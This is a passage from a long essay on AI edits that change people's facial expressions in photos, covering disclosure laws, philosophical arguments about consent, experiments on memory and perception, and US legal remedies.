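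The guidelines are stricter about the defence the White House gave for the arrest photo. Satire still needs disclosure under Article 50, though in a form that doesn't spoil the work. This lighter treatment applies only if the content is obviously satirical to the people who see it, and content that is both informative and creative is treated as informative. Deployers must also consider viewers who know little about AI, including elderly people. A ministry in the EU that published a similar picture today with news of a real arrest would struggle to justify leaving off a clear label by calling it a meme. The White House posted its picture more than six months before the rule took effect.

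All of this is the Commission's interpretation, which doesn't bind the courts. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the act means.

### Disclosure laws elsewhere

California's AI Transparency Act applies more directly to an added smile, because it has no equivalent of the EU's exemption for standard editing. A company therefore has less room to argue that a smile is too minor to count. The act covers companies whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users, and a 2025 amendment set its start date at 2 August 2026. These companies must put a hidden disclosure in images that their systems create or alter, with details such as the company's name, the system's version and the time. They must also offer a free detection tool and let users such as Ana choose whether to add a visible label.

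From 1 January 2027, the amendment also requires large online platforms to tell users about any provenance data they find in a file, and forbids them to knowingly remove it. The EU mostly just encourages platforms to do this. If the rule had applied to the video in The Washington Post's test, more of the eight platforms might have had to tell users about its provenance data.

In China, rules in force since September 2025 require people who publish AI-generated content online to declare it, and platforms must check files for hidden labels. Norway has required labels on some retouched advertisements since 2022, but only where the retouching changes a person's skin or the shape or size of their body, so an advertisement edited only to make someone look happier does not need a label.

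### What the label should tell people

A notice such as "edited with AI" does little to help viewers correct what they believe about Ben. His sister may assume that Ana removed a stranger from the background. She needs to know that the smile was edited before she can stop taking it as a sign that he is coping well.

However, a more exact label, such as "Ben's smile was added", also reveals that he wasn't smiling, and people who would never have noticed may start asking why. An editor who wants to be honest with viewers could therefore publicise what the person shown wanted to keep quiet. Ben might prefer the exact label, the original scowl or no picture at all, and Ana can't find out which by marking the file.

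## The view that the person shown should be asked

Even if Ana marks the edit, some people think she has skipped a step, because it is Ben's face and she didn't ask him. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A facial expression tells other people something about what a person feels.
2. People have a claim to decide how they present themselves to others.
3. An expression edit attributes to Ben a feeling that he did not show.
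4. Therefore Ana needs Ben's agreement, even if the smile flatters him and even if she marks the edit.

The premises fit an unmarked picture that Ana shares with people who know Ben. They fit less well if she keeps the picture to herself, or if she marks the edit, which tells viewers that Ben did not show the feeling. They also fit Best Take less well, because Ben did show the smile a few seconds earlier or later. Philosophers have given several reasons why a person might still have a complaint, but not all of them apply to something as mild as a smile.

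### Control over how others see him

The philosopher of law Andrei Marmor bases the right to privacy on people's interest in having "a reasonable measure of control" over how they present themselves (*What Is the Right to Privacy?*, quoted in the blog post *Marmor on Privacy*, 2014). To have that control, they need to be able to predict what others will learn from their behaviour. Marmor argues that someone violates the right by manipulating the conditions that make this possible, without adequate justification, so that people have significantly less control over what they reveal.

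When Ben keeps his mouth closed in front of a camera, he can normally expect anyone who looks at the photograph to see a closed mouth. Ana's edit changes what they see without his knowledge. This argument applies even if the smile doesn't degrade him, but only if other people see it. It is debatable whether one smile reduces his control "significantly". Marmor expects such disputes because he thinks people can reasonably differ about how much control they should have.

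Marmor thinks that telling people about a practice doesn't always make it acceptable. If a government announced that it would record every phone call, callers would know what to expect but would still lose control over an important part of their lives. Similarly, if everyone knew that phones add smiles, an edit would no longer surprise Ben, but he still couldn't count on a photograph to show him with a straight face.

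In *Self-Presentation and Privacy Online*, Véliz (2022) objects that self-presentation and privacy are different. An employer who makes staff wear formal clothes limits how they present themselves without learning anything private about them. An added smile likewise reveals no fact about Ben, so his complaint is better understood as one about self-presentation.

Véliz also thinks people can have too much control over how they appear, since people who aren't doctors shouldn't be able to pass as doctors. Ben can't reasonably claim control over everything that shapes other people's view of him. Ana may tell her friends that he looked miserable, and she may keep the photograph that shows it. He has a stronger claim against her editing the photograph to change his expression.

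Véliz also points out, in Ana's favor, that people protect each other's self-presentation all the time, for example by looking away when someone makes an embarrassing mistake. Editing Ben's eyes open after a blink is a similar courtesy, but changing his mouth may not be. Susser (2016) observes in *Information Privacy and Social Self-Authorship* that people conceal some things about themselves, reveal others, and work to shape what others make of them. Ben's straight face a month after a funeral could be part of that work.

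### A flattering smile he would not want

Adrienne de Ruiter deals more directly with flattery in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021). She asks whether the person would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. She argues that people have a fundamental moral right to protection against the manipulation of realistic digital images of their face and voice, because face and voice are so closely linked to identity.

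On this account, Ben's own standards matter more than Ana's taste. A man who never smiles in photographs can object to an added smile even if all his friends think it suits him. The case against the edit is stronger if it also deceives people or if Ana made it to mock him, but his objection counts without either. However, Ben has little to complain about under this argument if he would have been happy with the smile, so the main reason to ask him is that Ana may not know whether he would be.

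### Having to explain himself

A fake can also harm someone without fooling anyone. In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Rini and Cohen (2022) define illocutionary harm as illegitimately forcing a person to say something they would rather not say. They illustrate it with a story, almost certainly untrue, about the American politician Lyndon Johnson, who supposedly told an aide to spread an obscene rumour about an opponent. When the aide protested that nobody would believe it, Johnson said he just wanted to make the man deny it.

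Suppose Ben's aunt sees the wedding picture and writes that she is glad he is feeling better. He can let her keep believing that, or tell her he wasn't smiling and perhaps explain why. If a caption disclosed the edit, she might just ask about that instead. The argument therefore applies to mild edits, including labeled ones, but only when someone's reaction puts pressure on the person shown to respond. Nekima Levy Armstrong faced far more pressure after the White House added tears to her arrest photo, and she responded with a video of the arrest.

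Rini and Cohen think this harm can occur even when the fake is accurate. They cite Kristen Roupenian's short story "Cat Person", in which a student's friend takes her phone and texts a man that the student isn't interested in him. The message is true, but the student is horrified because she would never have put it so bluntly. Ben may have enjoyed the wedding and kept a solemn face out of respect for his father. The smile Ana added would then match his mood but still show his relatives something he had chosen not to show them.

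One of their other arguments concerns pornographic fakes, which they see as a way of dominating the women shown. In another, they imagine a sustained campaign of slightly changed videos that makes the victim doubt their own memory. Neither argument applies to a friend who brightens someone's expression in one wedding photo.

### A wrong without any harm

These arguments give Ben little to complain about if the picture stays on Ana's phone, but the broadest case for consent gives him a complaint even then. Kirkpatrick (2026) argues in *Deepfakes at face value* that people have an interest in deciding who may do what with their image, and that violating it is wrong even when nothing bad follows. He compares it to trespass. Someone who walks through your house while you are out has wronged you even if they break and take nothing.

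Kirkpatrick's reason is that people should choose the actions attributed to them. A model that uses Ben's features to generate a performance makes him appear to do something he didn't choose. A watermark may stop viewers from being fooled, but it doesn't give Ana permission, just as admitting to a forgery doesn't give the forger the right to sign.

If this is right, Ana needs to ask Ben even about a private, flattering and clearly marked edit. But the argument has two weaknesses when applied to a smile. Kirkpatrick bases it on a pornographic fake that only its maker can ever see, and he acknowledges that some readers won't share his intuition that making it is wrong. Those readers are unlikely to be persuaded about a smile, and readers who do share his intuition may object to the fake because it is sexual.

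The other weakness is in how Kirkpatrick distinguishes artists from algorithms. Kirkpatrick allows people to paint or draw someone without permission because the artist interprets the person, whereas an algorithm uses the person's features as raw material. But a generative editor may also redraw Ben's face when Ana only wants to remove a fence post behind him. If processing his features were enough to require permission, she would need his consent to remove the post. Kirkpatrick could sensibly reply that removing a post doesn't make Ben appear to do anything. But then what Ben appears to do matters more than whether an algorithm was used, and a smile drawn in pencil on a photographic negative would raise much the same problem.

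Kirkpatrick's comparison with trespass also leaves out how serious a wrong is. A neighbour who cuts across the corner of your lawn has trespassed, but few people would expect an apology. Even if Ana slightly wrongs Ben by editing her private copy, that may not be a good reason to make her message him. The case for asking is much stronger once she plans to show the picture to someone.

### Cases that test the argument

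**Group photos.** Consent to alteration can be given separately for each face in a group photo. If one wedding guest refuses, the editor can leave his face alone and still open the bride's eyes if she agrees, provided the software doesn't change his face in the process. Requiring everyone's agreement before any edit would be impractical for large groups. If each of twenty guests had a 95% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all twenty would agree only about 36% of the time. Publishing is different, because one guest who doesn't want to appear online can object to the whole picture.

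Parents normally make decisions for young children, but in family photography the parent is often also the editor, so asking the parent provides no independent check. This hardly matters for a blinking toddler, who isn't trying to present themselves in any particular way. But an eleven-year-old who refuses to smile may well be choosing how to appear, and can answer a simple question. Ana should ask the parents before she posts an edited picture of someone else's child.

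**People who have died.** Suppose Ben's aunt wants his late father to smile on the funeral card. Nobody can ask the father whether he agrees. Kirkpatrick accepts digital revivals of dead actors if the makers have "the relevant permissions", which leaves open who can give them. *Promising for patients or deeply disturbing?* discusses fakes of dead people in grief counselling and weighs the benefit to the patient against the rights of the person depicted. The aunt faces a similar conflict on a smaller scale. The best evidence of what the father would have wanted is what he said about photographs and how he posed for them. His close relatives should also have a say, because they knew him and will have to live with the card. If he never smiled in pictures, the edit could replace the face they want to remember.

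A politician can't expect newspapers to ask before printing a real scowl, because voters have an interest in seeing how politicians behave. That interest doesn't cover scowls that never happened. Public figures therefore have less control than private people over which of their real expressions others see, but about the same claim against invented ones.

**Satire.** Requiring satirists to get their targets' consent would prevent most satire. Kirkpatrick permits an animator's crude caricature of a politician, but his distinction between drawing and simulation could rule out the same joke in a realistic AI image. A better test seems to be whether the picture comments on the target's public conduct and whether viewers can see that it is a joke. The second condition can be hard to meet. Rini and Cohen describe a 2018 fake video of Donald Trump, released by a Belgian political party, that ended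 with a statement that it was fake. Some commenters apparently didn't notice. Ben is a wedding guest with no public role, so making him look drunk isn't satire by this test, even if it is funny.

**A person who would gladly have agreed.** Suppose Ben sees the smile and says he loves it. By de Ruiter's test, Ana has probably done nothing wrong. Kirkpatrick disagrees, using the example of a man who owes someone £50 and means to pay. The creditor steals his chequebook, forges his signature and takes exactly £50. The creditor has still wronged him, even though the man owed that amount.

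The comparison shows that wanting a result is different from authorising it. But the creditor also stole a chequebook, and people take signatures as proof of authorisation, while few think a smile in a group photo authorises anything. If Ben is delighted, insisting that he has a serious complaint would be pedantic. Ana still took a risk by making a decision that was his to make, and another guest might have reacted differently.

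### Asking first

Asking lets Ben decide before anyone else sees the picture. It works best if Ana sends him the edited version and says where she plans to post it, because he needs to see the edited smile to judge it. If he doesn't reply, he hasn't agreed.

Asking can be awkward. If Ana says "Why weren't you smiling? Can I fix it?", a grieving man has to explain himself, which is the burden Rini and Cohen object to. He can refuse without giving a reason if she instead says "I can leave your face as it was or use this version, whichever you prefer." He may also agree because he doesn't want to disappoint the bride. Consent under mild social pressure is still better than no consent, but Ana can reduce the pressure by making the unedited picture an equally easy choice.

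Companies can also ask the people in their photos for permission. In December 2025 the fashion retailer Zara was using AI to put models in new clothes and locations without another photo shoot. According to the South Wales Evening Post's *Zara using AI-edited models* (2025), which credits the newspaper City AM, the company had contacted models from earlier campaigns to ask permission to reuse and alter their pictures. Zara treated alteration as needing separate permission, even though it had a strong financial reason to make the edits.

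The edits changed clothes and settings, so the case doesn't show whether Zara would ask before changing an expression. Asking was also relatively easy, because the company knew who the models were and how to reach them. A model who hopes for more work may find it hard to refuse, just as Ben may find it hard to refuse the bride. But the example weakens the claim that asking is impractical for businesses that pay people to pose.

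### Presuming that he agrees

Ana can sometimes infer Ben's agreement without asking. If he has thanked her before for opening his eyes in a photo, she can reasonably do it again. She can also rely to some extent on what nearly everyone wants, but her inference gets weaker the more the edit changes what he appears to feel.

General approval of these edits doesn't show that a particular person would agree to one. Guerouaou, Vaiva and Aucouturier (2022), in *The shallow of your smile*, found that participants generally accepted software that changes the emotion in a voice, but Ana can't learn from this what Ben wants. Even if 19 people in 20 would welcome an added smile, Ben might be the one who wouldn't. The person who objects to a smile may be the one with the best reason not to have smiled, whereas someone who objects to having a blink corrected probably won't mind much.

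Stanford University's dining banner shows what can happen when an institution treats permission for one use of a photograph as permission for others. Molloy (2026) broke the story in the student newspaper The Stanford Review on 21 September 2026, in *Stanford R&DE Uses AI to Race Swap Students for Advertising*. Molloy reported that an AI-generated Black woman had replaced a student, Billy Ramirez, in a promotional picture. The two students beside him looked thinner. Ramirez said he found it "hilarious" at first, but later felt "silenced and erased" from a picture that was supposed to include him.

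The original photo came from a Lunar New Year celebration in 2024, and the university had already used it unaltered, according to KQED's *Stanford AI Usage, ‘Face Swaps’ on Campus Banner Sparks National Backlash*. The students may well have accepted that earlier use. Zachary Henderson, a law professor quoted in ABC News' *Students outraged after Stanford University uses AI to alter race* (2026), said that if he were one of the two students who remained, he would ask "what was the consent that I actually gave".

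Those two students are closer to Ben's position than Ramirez is, because they were still in the picture, with different faces, while Ramirez had disappeared from it. It is unclear whether the editor asked for thinner faces or the software made the change unasked. An editor who doesn't compare the faces with the originals may not realise there is anything to ask the students about.

Stanford removed the banners and confirmed that the edit broke its policy, which prohibits using AI to produce or alter images of the university's people and events. The university said that failing to disclose the edit was also a violation. The policy so protects the accuracy of the university's pictures more than the students' choice. Under a consent rule, the university could have altered the two students' faces if they had agreed. Their agreement would not have resolved Ramirez's complaint or made viewers aware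 that one of the diners didn't exist.

### Letting him object afterwards

A right to object is less work for Ana, because she only has to act if Ben complains. This can be reasonable in a small family chat, where everyone sees the picture quickly and she can replace it. But Ben has to find the picture, notice the edit and speak up, possibly after other people have saved copies. If he doesn't remember his expression at that moment, he may not realise it was changed.

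Meta tried a version of this system on a very large scale when it launched its Muse Image model on 7 July 2026. One feature let people tag any adult's public Instagram account and include that person in an AI picture. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* explains that the feature was on by default. Account holders could opt out, but Meta didn't notify them when somebody used their likeness.

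Meta said the tool had protections against violent, sexual and defamatory images of real people, but those protections don't help someone who objects to a cheerful image of themselves. The consumer group Public Citizen said people shouldn't wake up to find that their face had become "raw material for someone else's AI experiment". CAA, a talent agency, wanted Meta to get clear, documented consent first, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA advised its members to opt out.

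Meta's position had some merit, since people with public accounts had chosen to let strangers see their pictures and could change the setting. But letting strangers look at a face is different from letting them make new pictures of it, and a default setting is poor evidence that someone has agreed to either. Many account holders wouldn't have known that the setting existed.

Meta dropped the feature after three days. CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) reports that it was still unclear whether Meta would keep or delete pictures others had already made, even for people who had opted out. The withdrawal shows that the public reaction hurt Meta, but it doesn't show that most users objected, because unions and campaigners are louder than people who don't mind.

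Meta could have fixed part of the problem by showing people each picture of themselves before its maker could download it, so that they could object in time. Ana can give Ben the same chance by sending him the wedding picture and waiting for his answer before she posts it.

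## What experiments show about viewers, memory and the people shown

Supporters of all four views make assumptions about how people react to an altered face. The case for asking Ben is stronger if people in his position usually object. If the edited picture can replace what the guests remember, that is a reason to keep records unaltered. And if viewers treat Ben differently because of the smile, he has something at stake even if he never sees the picture. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions, but mostly on people who edit or look at pictures, and rarely on people in Ben's position.

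### What editors accept in their own photos

In *I'm happy even though it's not real*, Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) watched twelve people in Australia edit photographs from their own lives. Each person brought three photos, from about one, five and ten years earlier, and typed instructions to a FLUX image model on a university laptop. For each photo, the researchers suggested four reasons for editing it, such as bringing it closer to how the person had felt or preparing it to show to others. Participants could skip any of these, and did so 39 times out of 144. The researchers then held interviews of about 45 minutes.

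The participants made 133 edit requests, of which 54 concerned people and 16 concerned faces. They rated each result for realness from 1 to 5, where 3 meant as real as the original. Changes to the surroundings averaged 4.16 and changes to faces only 2.80, even though the averages leave out edits that failed outright. In the interviews, nine of the twelve objected to changes that affected a person's identity. One woman said an altered face was like "looking at another person".

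Two women liked their new smiles. One of them thought the smile in her ten-year-old photo was very good, but said her five-year-old photo "doesn't look like me". Three Asian participants disliked the broad, white-toothed smiles the model gave them, and one said, "It doesn't feel like my own smile."

These reactions mix objections to changing faces at all with disappointment at the results, and the realness score measures only the disappointment. The participants had typed sixteen requests to change a face, so a model that drew their smiles better might have met less resistance. But the people who complained about the smiles were looking at themselves and knew what their own smiles look like. Ben would also know his own smile better than Ana does, so a smile that satisfies her could still look wrong to him.

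The study used a small sample and a single tool. Unlike Ben, its participants chose every edit and could reject any result they disliked. One prompt was "Change the boy's face to the smile face", but Wu and colleagues interviewed only the people who typed the prompts.

The study's main idea is "felt memory", a person's sense of how a moment felt rather than what the camera recorded. All twelve participants cared more about matching their felt memory than about accuracy. One woman remembered an unbearably hot day, but her photograph looked overcast, so she added sunshine. Participants rated weather edits 4.75 on average for realness, meaning they found them more real than the untouched photographs, but there were only four such requests.

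This is the best evidence so far for the claim by Google's Isaac Reynolds that people want pictures to match their memories, though it supports the claim much more strongly for sunshine than for faces. The participants also mostly adjusted pictures to fit their own memories, so none of the results suggests that Ben would accept a smile because it matches Ana's memory.

### Altering someone without their knowledge

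There are few surveys, if any, of people whose photos someone else has edited. *Imago Obscura* (2025), a study of photo sharing, comes fairly close. It describes a tool that points out privacy risks in a picture and suggests ways to reduce them. One participant disliked posting pictures of other people without their consent. Another reconsidered a picture they had already shared after remembering that someone in it was particular about privacy. The tool had just prompted them to think about privacy, so their remarks don't show how often people consider consent unprompted. They were also talking about permission to publish a picture, not to alter it.

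The French study of voices by Guerouaou and colleagues deals directly with altered expression. They told 303 people, most of them students, about an imaginary device that could change the emotion in a voice as someone spoke. Each person read twelve short scenarios, such as a depressed patient who wants to sound more enthusiastic to close relatives, or a waiter who wants more tips, and rated how morally acceptable each use was from 1 to 9.

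Open use of the device received an average rating of 6.49, and use that the speaker hid from other people received 6.08. The average fell to 3.3 when a doctor or life coach hid the alteration from the person using the device, even though secrecy would make the device work better in that scenario. People were about as tolerant when they imagined using the device themselves (6.43) as when they imagined someone else using it (6.55).

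People in this study were much more troubled when the altered person wasn't told about the change than when the audience wasn't told. If they feel the same way about photographs, Ana's failure to ask Ben would bother them more than her failure to label the picture. That would favour the consent view over the marking view, at least as a description of what people mind.

People may react less strongly to Ana, though. The low score came from scenarios in which a trusted adviser lies to a client about a device the client wears. Ana has no professional duty to Ben, and she may simply not have mentioned the edit. The device also changes a voice while its owner is trying to talk to someone, whereas a photo is edited afterwards. The device was hypothetical and always worked, so nobody had to listen to a bad imitation of themselves. People probably dislike secrecy about photos too, but a score of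 3.3 is a poor guide to how strongly they would feel about one edited smile.

The kind of emotion also mattered. Participants found it more acceptable to reduce anxiety (6.8) or anger (6.5) in a voice than to enhance a smile (6.3), though all three scores were on the favourable side and the differences were modest. Guerouaou and colleagues suggest that people may value help controlling emotions they show involuntarily, and see smiling as more deliberate. If so, adding a smile seems less like helping someone and more like making a choice for them. Fixing Ben's blink and changing his mouth differ in a similar way.

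### Whether an altered picture changes memory

Psychologists studied the effects of doctored photographs on memory long before generative editing. In 2007, Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus reported that people who saw a doctored photograph of a 2003 protest in Rome, with signs of confrontation added, remembered the protest as more violent than people who saw the original. In another experiment, half of the participants developed complete or partial false memories after seeing a fake photograph from their own childhood. They had also gone through three interviews with guided imagery exercises, so the photograph was not the only influence on their memories.

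*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) tested AI edits with much less prompting. In the study, 200 people in the United States spent two minutes looking through 24 photographs and then two minutes playing Pac-Man. Depending on their group, they next saw the same photographs again, the same set with half the photographs altered by AI, or short AI-generated videos made from the unedited or the edited pictures. Finally, they answered a question about each original, with the relevant detail covered up. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure.

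People who saw the unedited photographs twice got 18.9% of answers about the twelve key pictures wrong. Those who saw edited photographs the second time got 31.4% wrong, which is 1.67 times as many, or about one and a half more mistakes in twelve questions. Videos of the edited pictures raised the figure to 38.7%. The table shows the percentage of false memories by what the edit changed.

| Subject of the edit | Unedited photos | Edited photos | Videos of edited photos |
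|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.0% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| Objects | 15.6% | 20.9% | 36.7% |
| Surroundings | 9.5% | 24.8% | 33.3% |

In the edited photographs, errors about people rose by almost 23 percentage points, more than errors about either of the other subjects. Pataranutaporn and colleagues still conclude that details of people are less open to distortion than surroundings, because errors about surroundings grew by a larger proportion. But the percentage-point increase is more relevant than the ratio to how many viewers will misremember a face.

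The figure for people still doesn't isolate the effect of an added smile, because it combines a change to a woman's expression with much larger changes, such as giving a runner a different ethnicity and changing the gender of someone in a group. One of the test questions was whether participants remembered a bride smiling in the original picture. This is the closest the experiment comes to Ana's wedding photo, but the published averages don't separate it from the rest.

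People who saw edited photographs were also slightly more confident in their false memories, at 5.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.5, though the increase was statistically clear only for videos of edited pictures. The "AI-enhanced" label on the second set didn't prevent the errors. Younger people made slightly more errors, with an estimated difference of about one extra false memory in twelve for someone thirty years younger. Familiarity with AI filters and scepticism towards official information made no reliable difference.

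Participants in the experiment saw pictures of strangers for about five seconds each. A few minutes later, they had to tell two nearly identical sets apart from memory. A guest who spent the evening at Ben's table has much more to remember, including what he said and how he sounded, and should be harder to mislead. But if the edited picture hangs in a hallway for ten years, the guest will see it far more often than the participants saw theirs, which could make the guest easier to mislead. Pataranutaporn and colleagues expect repeated exposure to strengthen the effect, but they tested people only once, on the same day.

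If Ben's aunt missed the wedding, she has no memory of it to distort, but she would believe something false because she trusted the picture. Ana knows about the edit for now. The researchers suspect that people eventually forget edits they made themselves, but they left this for a later study. Ben may remember his own mood better than his expression, and it is unclear whether a smiling picture could change either memory.

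Eight of the twelve editors in Australia worried that convincing edits might change their memories. One woman had swapped hats with a friend on a trip, and she asked the model to put her own hat back on her. She said the result looked so real that years later she might forget "the little story about swapping hats with my friend". Replacing Ben's closed mouth could remove the same kind of clue, because someone who later wondered why he looked so serious might have remembered the funeral.

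Yet all twelve also said that editing made them notice details or recall things they had forgotten. This is a point in favour of editing old photographs, but without an independent record of the events, Wu and colleagues couldn't check whether the memories were accurate. Someone who vividly remembers a scene after editing a photo of it may have recalled it or invented part of it, and the two can feel the same.

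A false memory may be welcome. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that therapists could use gently altered pictures to make distressing memories easier to bear, and that a picture of someone speaking with better posture could build that person's confidence. They didn't test either idea. They would require professional supervision for the therapy and full disclosure for the confidence-building, so the person would know about the alteration. To give Ben a happier memory on those terms, Ana would have to tell him what she changed.

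### Whether an altered smile changes how people treat someone

The clearest evidence that an altered smile affects other people's judgements comes from a speed-dating experiment. In *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction* (2024), Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues set up four-minute video dates for 31 single heterosexual people with an average age of 22. Software tracked each face and raised or lowered the smile by a constant, subtle amount throughout the call. Participants saw their partner's altered smile but never their own.

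Each participant had up to four dates, which covered the possible combinations: both smiles raised, both lowered, or one raised and the other lowered. Before each date, participants looked at a photograph of their partner and predicted on seven-point scales how the date would go. Afterwards, they rated the date on the same scales. The researchers analysed the change between the two ratings and adjusted for some people giving or receiving higher ratings than others.

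When the software had increased a partner's smile, participants thought the partner was more eager to see them again, by about 0.33 points. Their own wish to see the partner again was strongest when the software had increased both smiles. Nothing in the debriefing suggested that anyone had noticed the alteration. Participants didn't rate the partners with increased smiles as smiling reliably more, so the smiles seem to have affected what they believed about a partner's feelings without their knowing why.

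A participant's own altered smile could matter even though only the partner saw it, probably because the partner behaved differently in response. For instance, the resonance of men's voices changed when they spoke to women whose smiles the software had raised, although there was no evidence that people copied the altered smiles with their own faces. A photograph can't produce this back-and-forth, so we can learn little about Ben from the result for attraction.

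The other result is more relevant because the daters took an altered smile as evidence of what someone felt, as Ben's sister might when she sees the wedding photo. The daters were strangers looking for signs of interest, whereas she knows her brother and has other ways to find out how he is. She should therefore rely less on the picture, unless she decides not to ring him because of it.

Smiles in still photographs seem to matter to strangers too. *Smiles in Profiles* (2022) examines a sample of 45,000 borrower profiles on Kiva, a site where people lend small sums. Borrowers whose smiles an algorithm classed as genuine collected an estimated 15.3 more in cash per day than borrowers who didn't smile. For smiles classed as forced, the estimated difference was 0.8, too small to distinguish from no effect. The estimates adjust for other visible differences between profiles, but borrowers with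 genuine smiles might differ in ways that the data don't capture.

The camera recorded all of these smiles. If the pattern also holds for smiles made by software, a convincing one could win Ben goodwill from strangers, but a clumsy one could look forced and gain him nothing. Researchers who generate expressions for experiments face a similar problem. *A deepfake-based study on facial expressiveness and social outcomes*, which uses videos made from selfies to study job interviews, warns that shadows, glasses or the slightest expression in the selfie can leave visible flaws. It also warns that people in different regions may judge an expressive face differently.

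Whether viewers believe a smile is real can matter as much as how it looks. *Deepfake smiles matter less* reports that when people presumed a smiling face was a deepfake, they initially responded to it not much more strongly than to a neutral face. Presumed deepfakes of angry faces had the same emotional impact as real ones. At a later stage of processing, people evaluated the presumed deepfake smiles more intensely.

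The difference between smiles and anger is a problem for anyone relying on labels. A notice that AI added Ben's smile might remove much of its emotional effect, while the same notice on a hostile or humiliating picture might remove little. Applying this result to the White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong is a guess, because the picture showed tears, not anger, and viewers knew who she was. But it suggests that people who learned the tears were fake may still have felt something when they saw them.

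*Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media* (Gebhardt, Willardt and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason not to expect too much of any single picture. The researchers wanted to help people spend less time online by making images less emotionally intense. Their strongest method used a diffusion model to change the content of photographs, including clothing, apparent age and facial expressions. In one example, it alters the expressions of a bride and groom.

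In a first study, 56 people rated twelve images in several versions. The diffusion edits moved their feelings from slightly unpleasant to about neutral and made those feelings less intense, without a clear loss of image quality. The researchers then chose pictures that the editing had visibly changed, put them into a social media feed and analysed the behaviour of 182 people. People who saw the edited feed reported much the same feelings as people who saw the original one, and they stayed about as long. Among those who left before time ran out, people with the edited feed left sooner, but the researchers found this only in a later, exploratory analysis.

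Because the edits changed so much at once, neither study can isolate the effect of an expression. Both measured how viewers felt, not what they thought of the person in the picture. However, they suggest that an edit that clearly affects people who study pictures one at a time may hardly affect people who scroll past them. A stranger who sees Ben in Ana's feed for half a second probably won't give his smile further thought, but a relative who stops to look at him is more likely to draw conclusions from it.

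### Consent in the experiments themselves

Some of these researchers altered real people's faces, so they had to deal with the issue of consent. Gebhardt and colleagues built their feed from a collection of influencers' Instagram posts. They acknowledge that their method changes depictions of people who haven't agreed to it, and that the same would apply to a user's friends and family. Showing the altered version privately to one viewer would make it less likely to spread but wouldn't rule that out. The software could leave people unedited, but then it couldn't alter the content that provokes the strongest reactions. The researchers say this problem needs to be solved before anyone releases such a tool.

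The speed daters come closest to Ben's position, because other people saw them with expressions they hadn't made and responded to those expressions. They had given written consent to take part, but learned about the smiles only afterwards, when Arias-Sarah and colleagues told everyone what the software had done and explained that it could account for anything uncomfortable in the conversations. In their article, they call this use, in which a third party secretly controls how two people see each other, the "most dystopic scenario". Ana does something similar on a much smaller scale when she changes what Ben's aunt sees of him.

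The debriefing covered sound and image quality, whether the daters felt they had been able to make a fair impression, and whether they suspected they had seen an altered smile. It did not cover whether they minded the software's changes to their own faces, although they had just learned about those changes and were well placed to answer.

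## What the law lets the person shown object to

Suppose Ben agreed only to pose, and Ana won't change back a smile he dislikes. His legal options depend mostly on where they live and whether she keeps the edited photo, posts it on a public page, or sells it to a company that uses it to advertise sparkling wine.

Few laws mention facial expressions. Ben would have to rely on rules about advertising, reputation, personal data or portraits, or on a newer likeness right, which legally lets people control some uses of their face, voice or image.

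### Advertising, false light and defamation in the United States

Ben's best claim is against the wine company. Most US states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control commercial uses of their identity. Under California's Civil Code, he would have to show that the company knowingly used his photograph to advertise or sell something, that he hadn't consented, and that viewers could readily identify him. He could recover $750 or his actual losses, whichever is more, plus the company's profits from the use. California exempts news, sports and political campaigns. New York's Civil Rights Law requires written consent and lets him ask a court to stop the advertisement. Both laws apply whether or not the photograph was edited, so he would have the same claim if the company had printed the original, in which he is scowling.

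The person shown doesn't need to be famous to object. In Fraley v. Facebook (2011), users sued over advertisements that presented their names and profile pictures to their friends as endorsements. A federal judge let the case proceed because a friend's endorsement can be valuable to an advertiser, and Facebook later settled for $20 million. In July 2025, in Lehrman v. Lovo, another federal judge let two voice actors pursue claims under New York's law against a company they accused of selling AI copies of their voices.

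These laws don't help Ben if Ana only posts the wedding photo on her page, because that isn't advertising. Courts have protected publishers even when the alteration was drastic. In 1997 Los Angeles Magazine digitally altered a still of Dustin Hoffman from the film *Tootsie* to show him in a designer gown and heels. He won $3 million at trial, but a federal appeals court overturned the award in 2001. It held that the fashion feature wasn't an advertisement and found no clear evidence that the editors wanted readers to think they were seeing his real body.

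False light is a closer fit, because it deals with false impressions. Ben would have to prove that Ana gave wide publicity to something false about him, that a reasonable person would find it highly offensive, and that she knew it was false or recklessly ignored the risk. Ana knows the smile is false. But posting to a page with forty followers may not count as wide publicity, and few jurors would find a smile highly offensive. Some states, including New York, Texas and Florida, don't recognise the claim.

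In Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing (1974), the Supreme Court restored a jury's award for false light in a case that partly concerned an invented facial expression. A newspaper reporter had visited the home of Margaret Cantrell, whose husband had died in a bridge collapse. She was out, but he wrote that she wore "the same mask of non-expression she wore at the funeral". The article contained other falsehoods about the family.

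Flattery isn't always a defence either. In 1967 the baseball player Warren Spahn won a case in New York over a biography that invented scenes and falsely portrayed him as a war hero. But a false war record misrepresents a person much more than an edited smile in a group photo does. Ben would have a stronger case if Ana had edited him to look drunk.

To win a defamation claim, he would have to prove that a false statement of fact reached other people and damaged his reputation, and that Ana was at least negligent. People rarely think less of a man for smiling, though the wine advertisement might harm his reputation if he were known for campaigning against alcohol. In Burton v. Crowell Publishing (1936), a steeplechase rider sued over a cigarette advertisement in which the camera angle accidentally made him look obscene. The appeals court held that ridicule could be defamatory even though no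 viewer would believe what the picture seemed to show. Later Supreme Court decisions protect speech that nobody could take as fact, so the rider might lose today.

Nekima Levy Armstrong, whose arrest photo the White House altered to show her sobbing, has a stronger case than Ben on almost every element, though she would face a different obstacle. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for some wrongs but excludes claims that arise out of libel or slander, and courts have often applied that exclusion to false light claims too.

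State laws on digital replicas don't cover Ana's post either. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 covers anyone who knowingly makes a person's likeness available to the public without permission, but it defines "likeness" as the use of a person's image for commercial purposes. Illinois's law, in force since January 2025, covers replicas in sound recordings and audiovisual works in which the person didn't appear, whereas Ana's picture is a still photograph in which Ben did appear.

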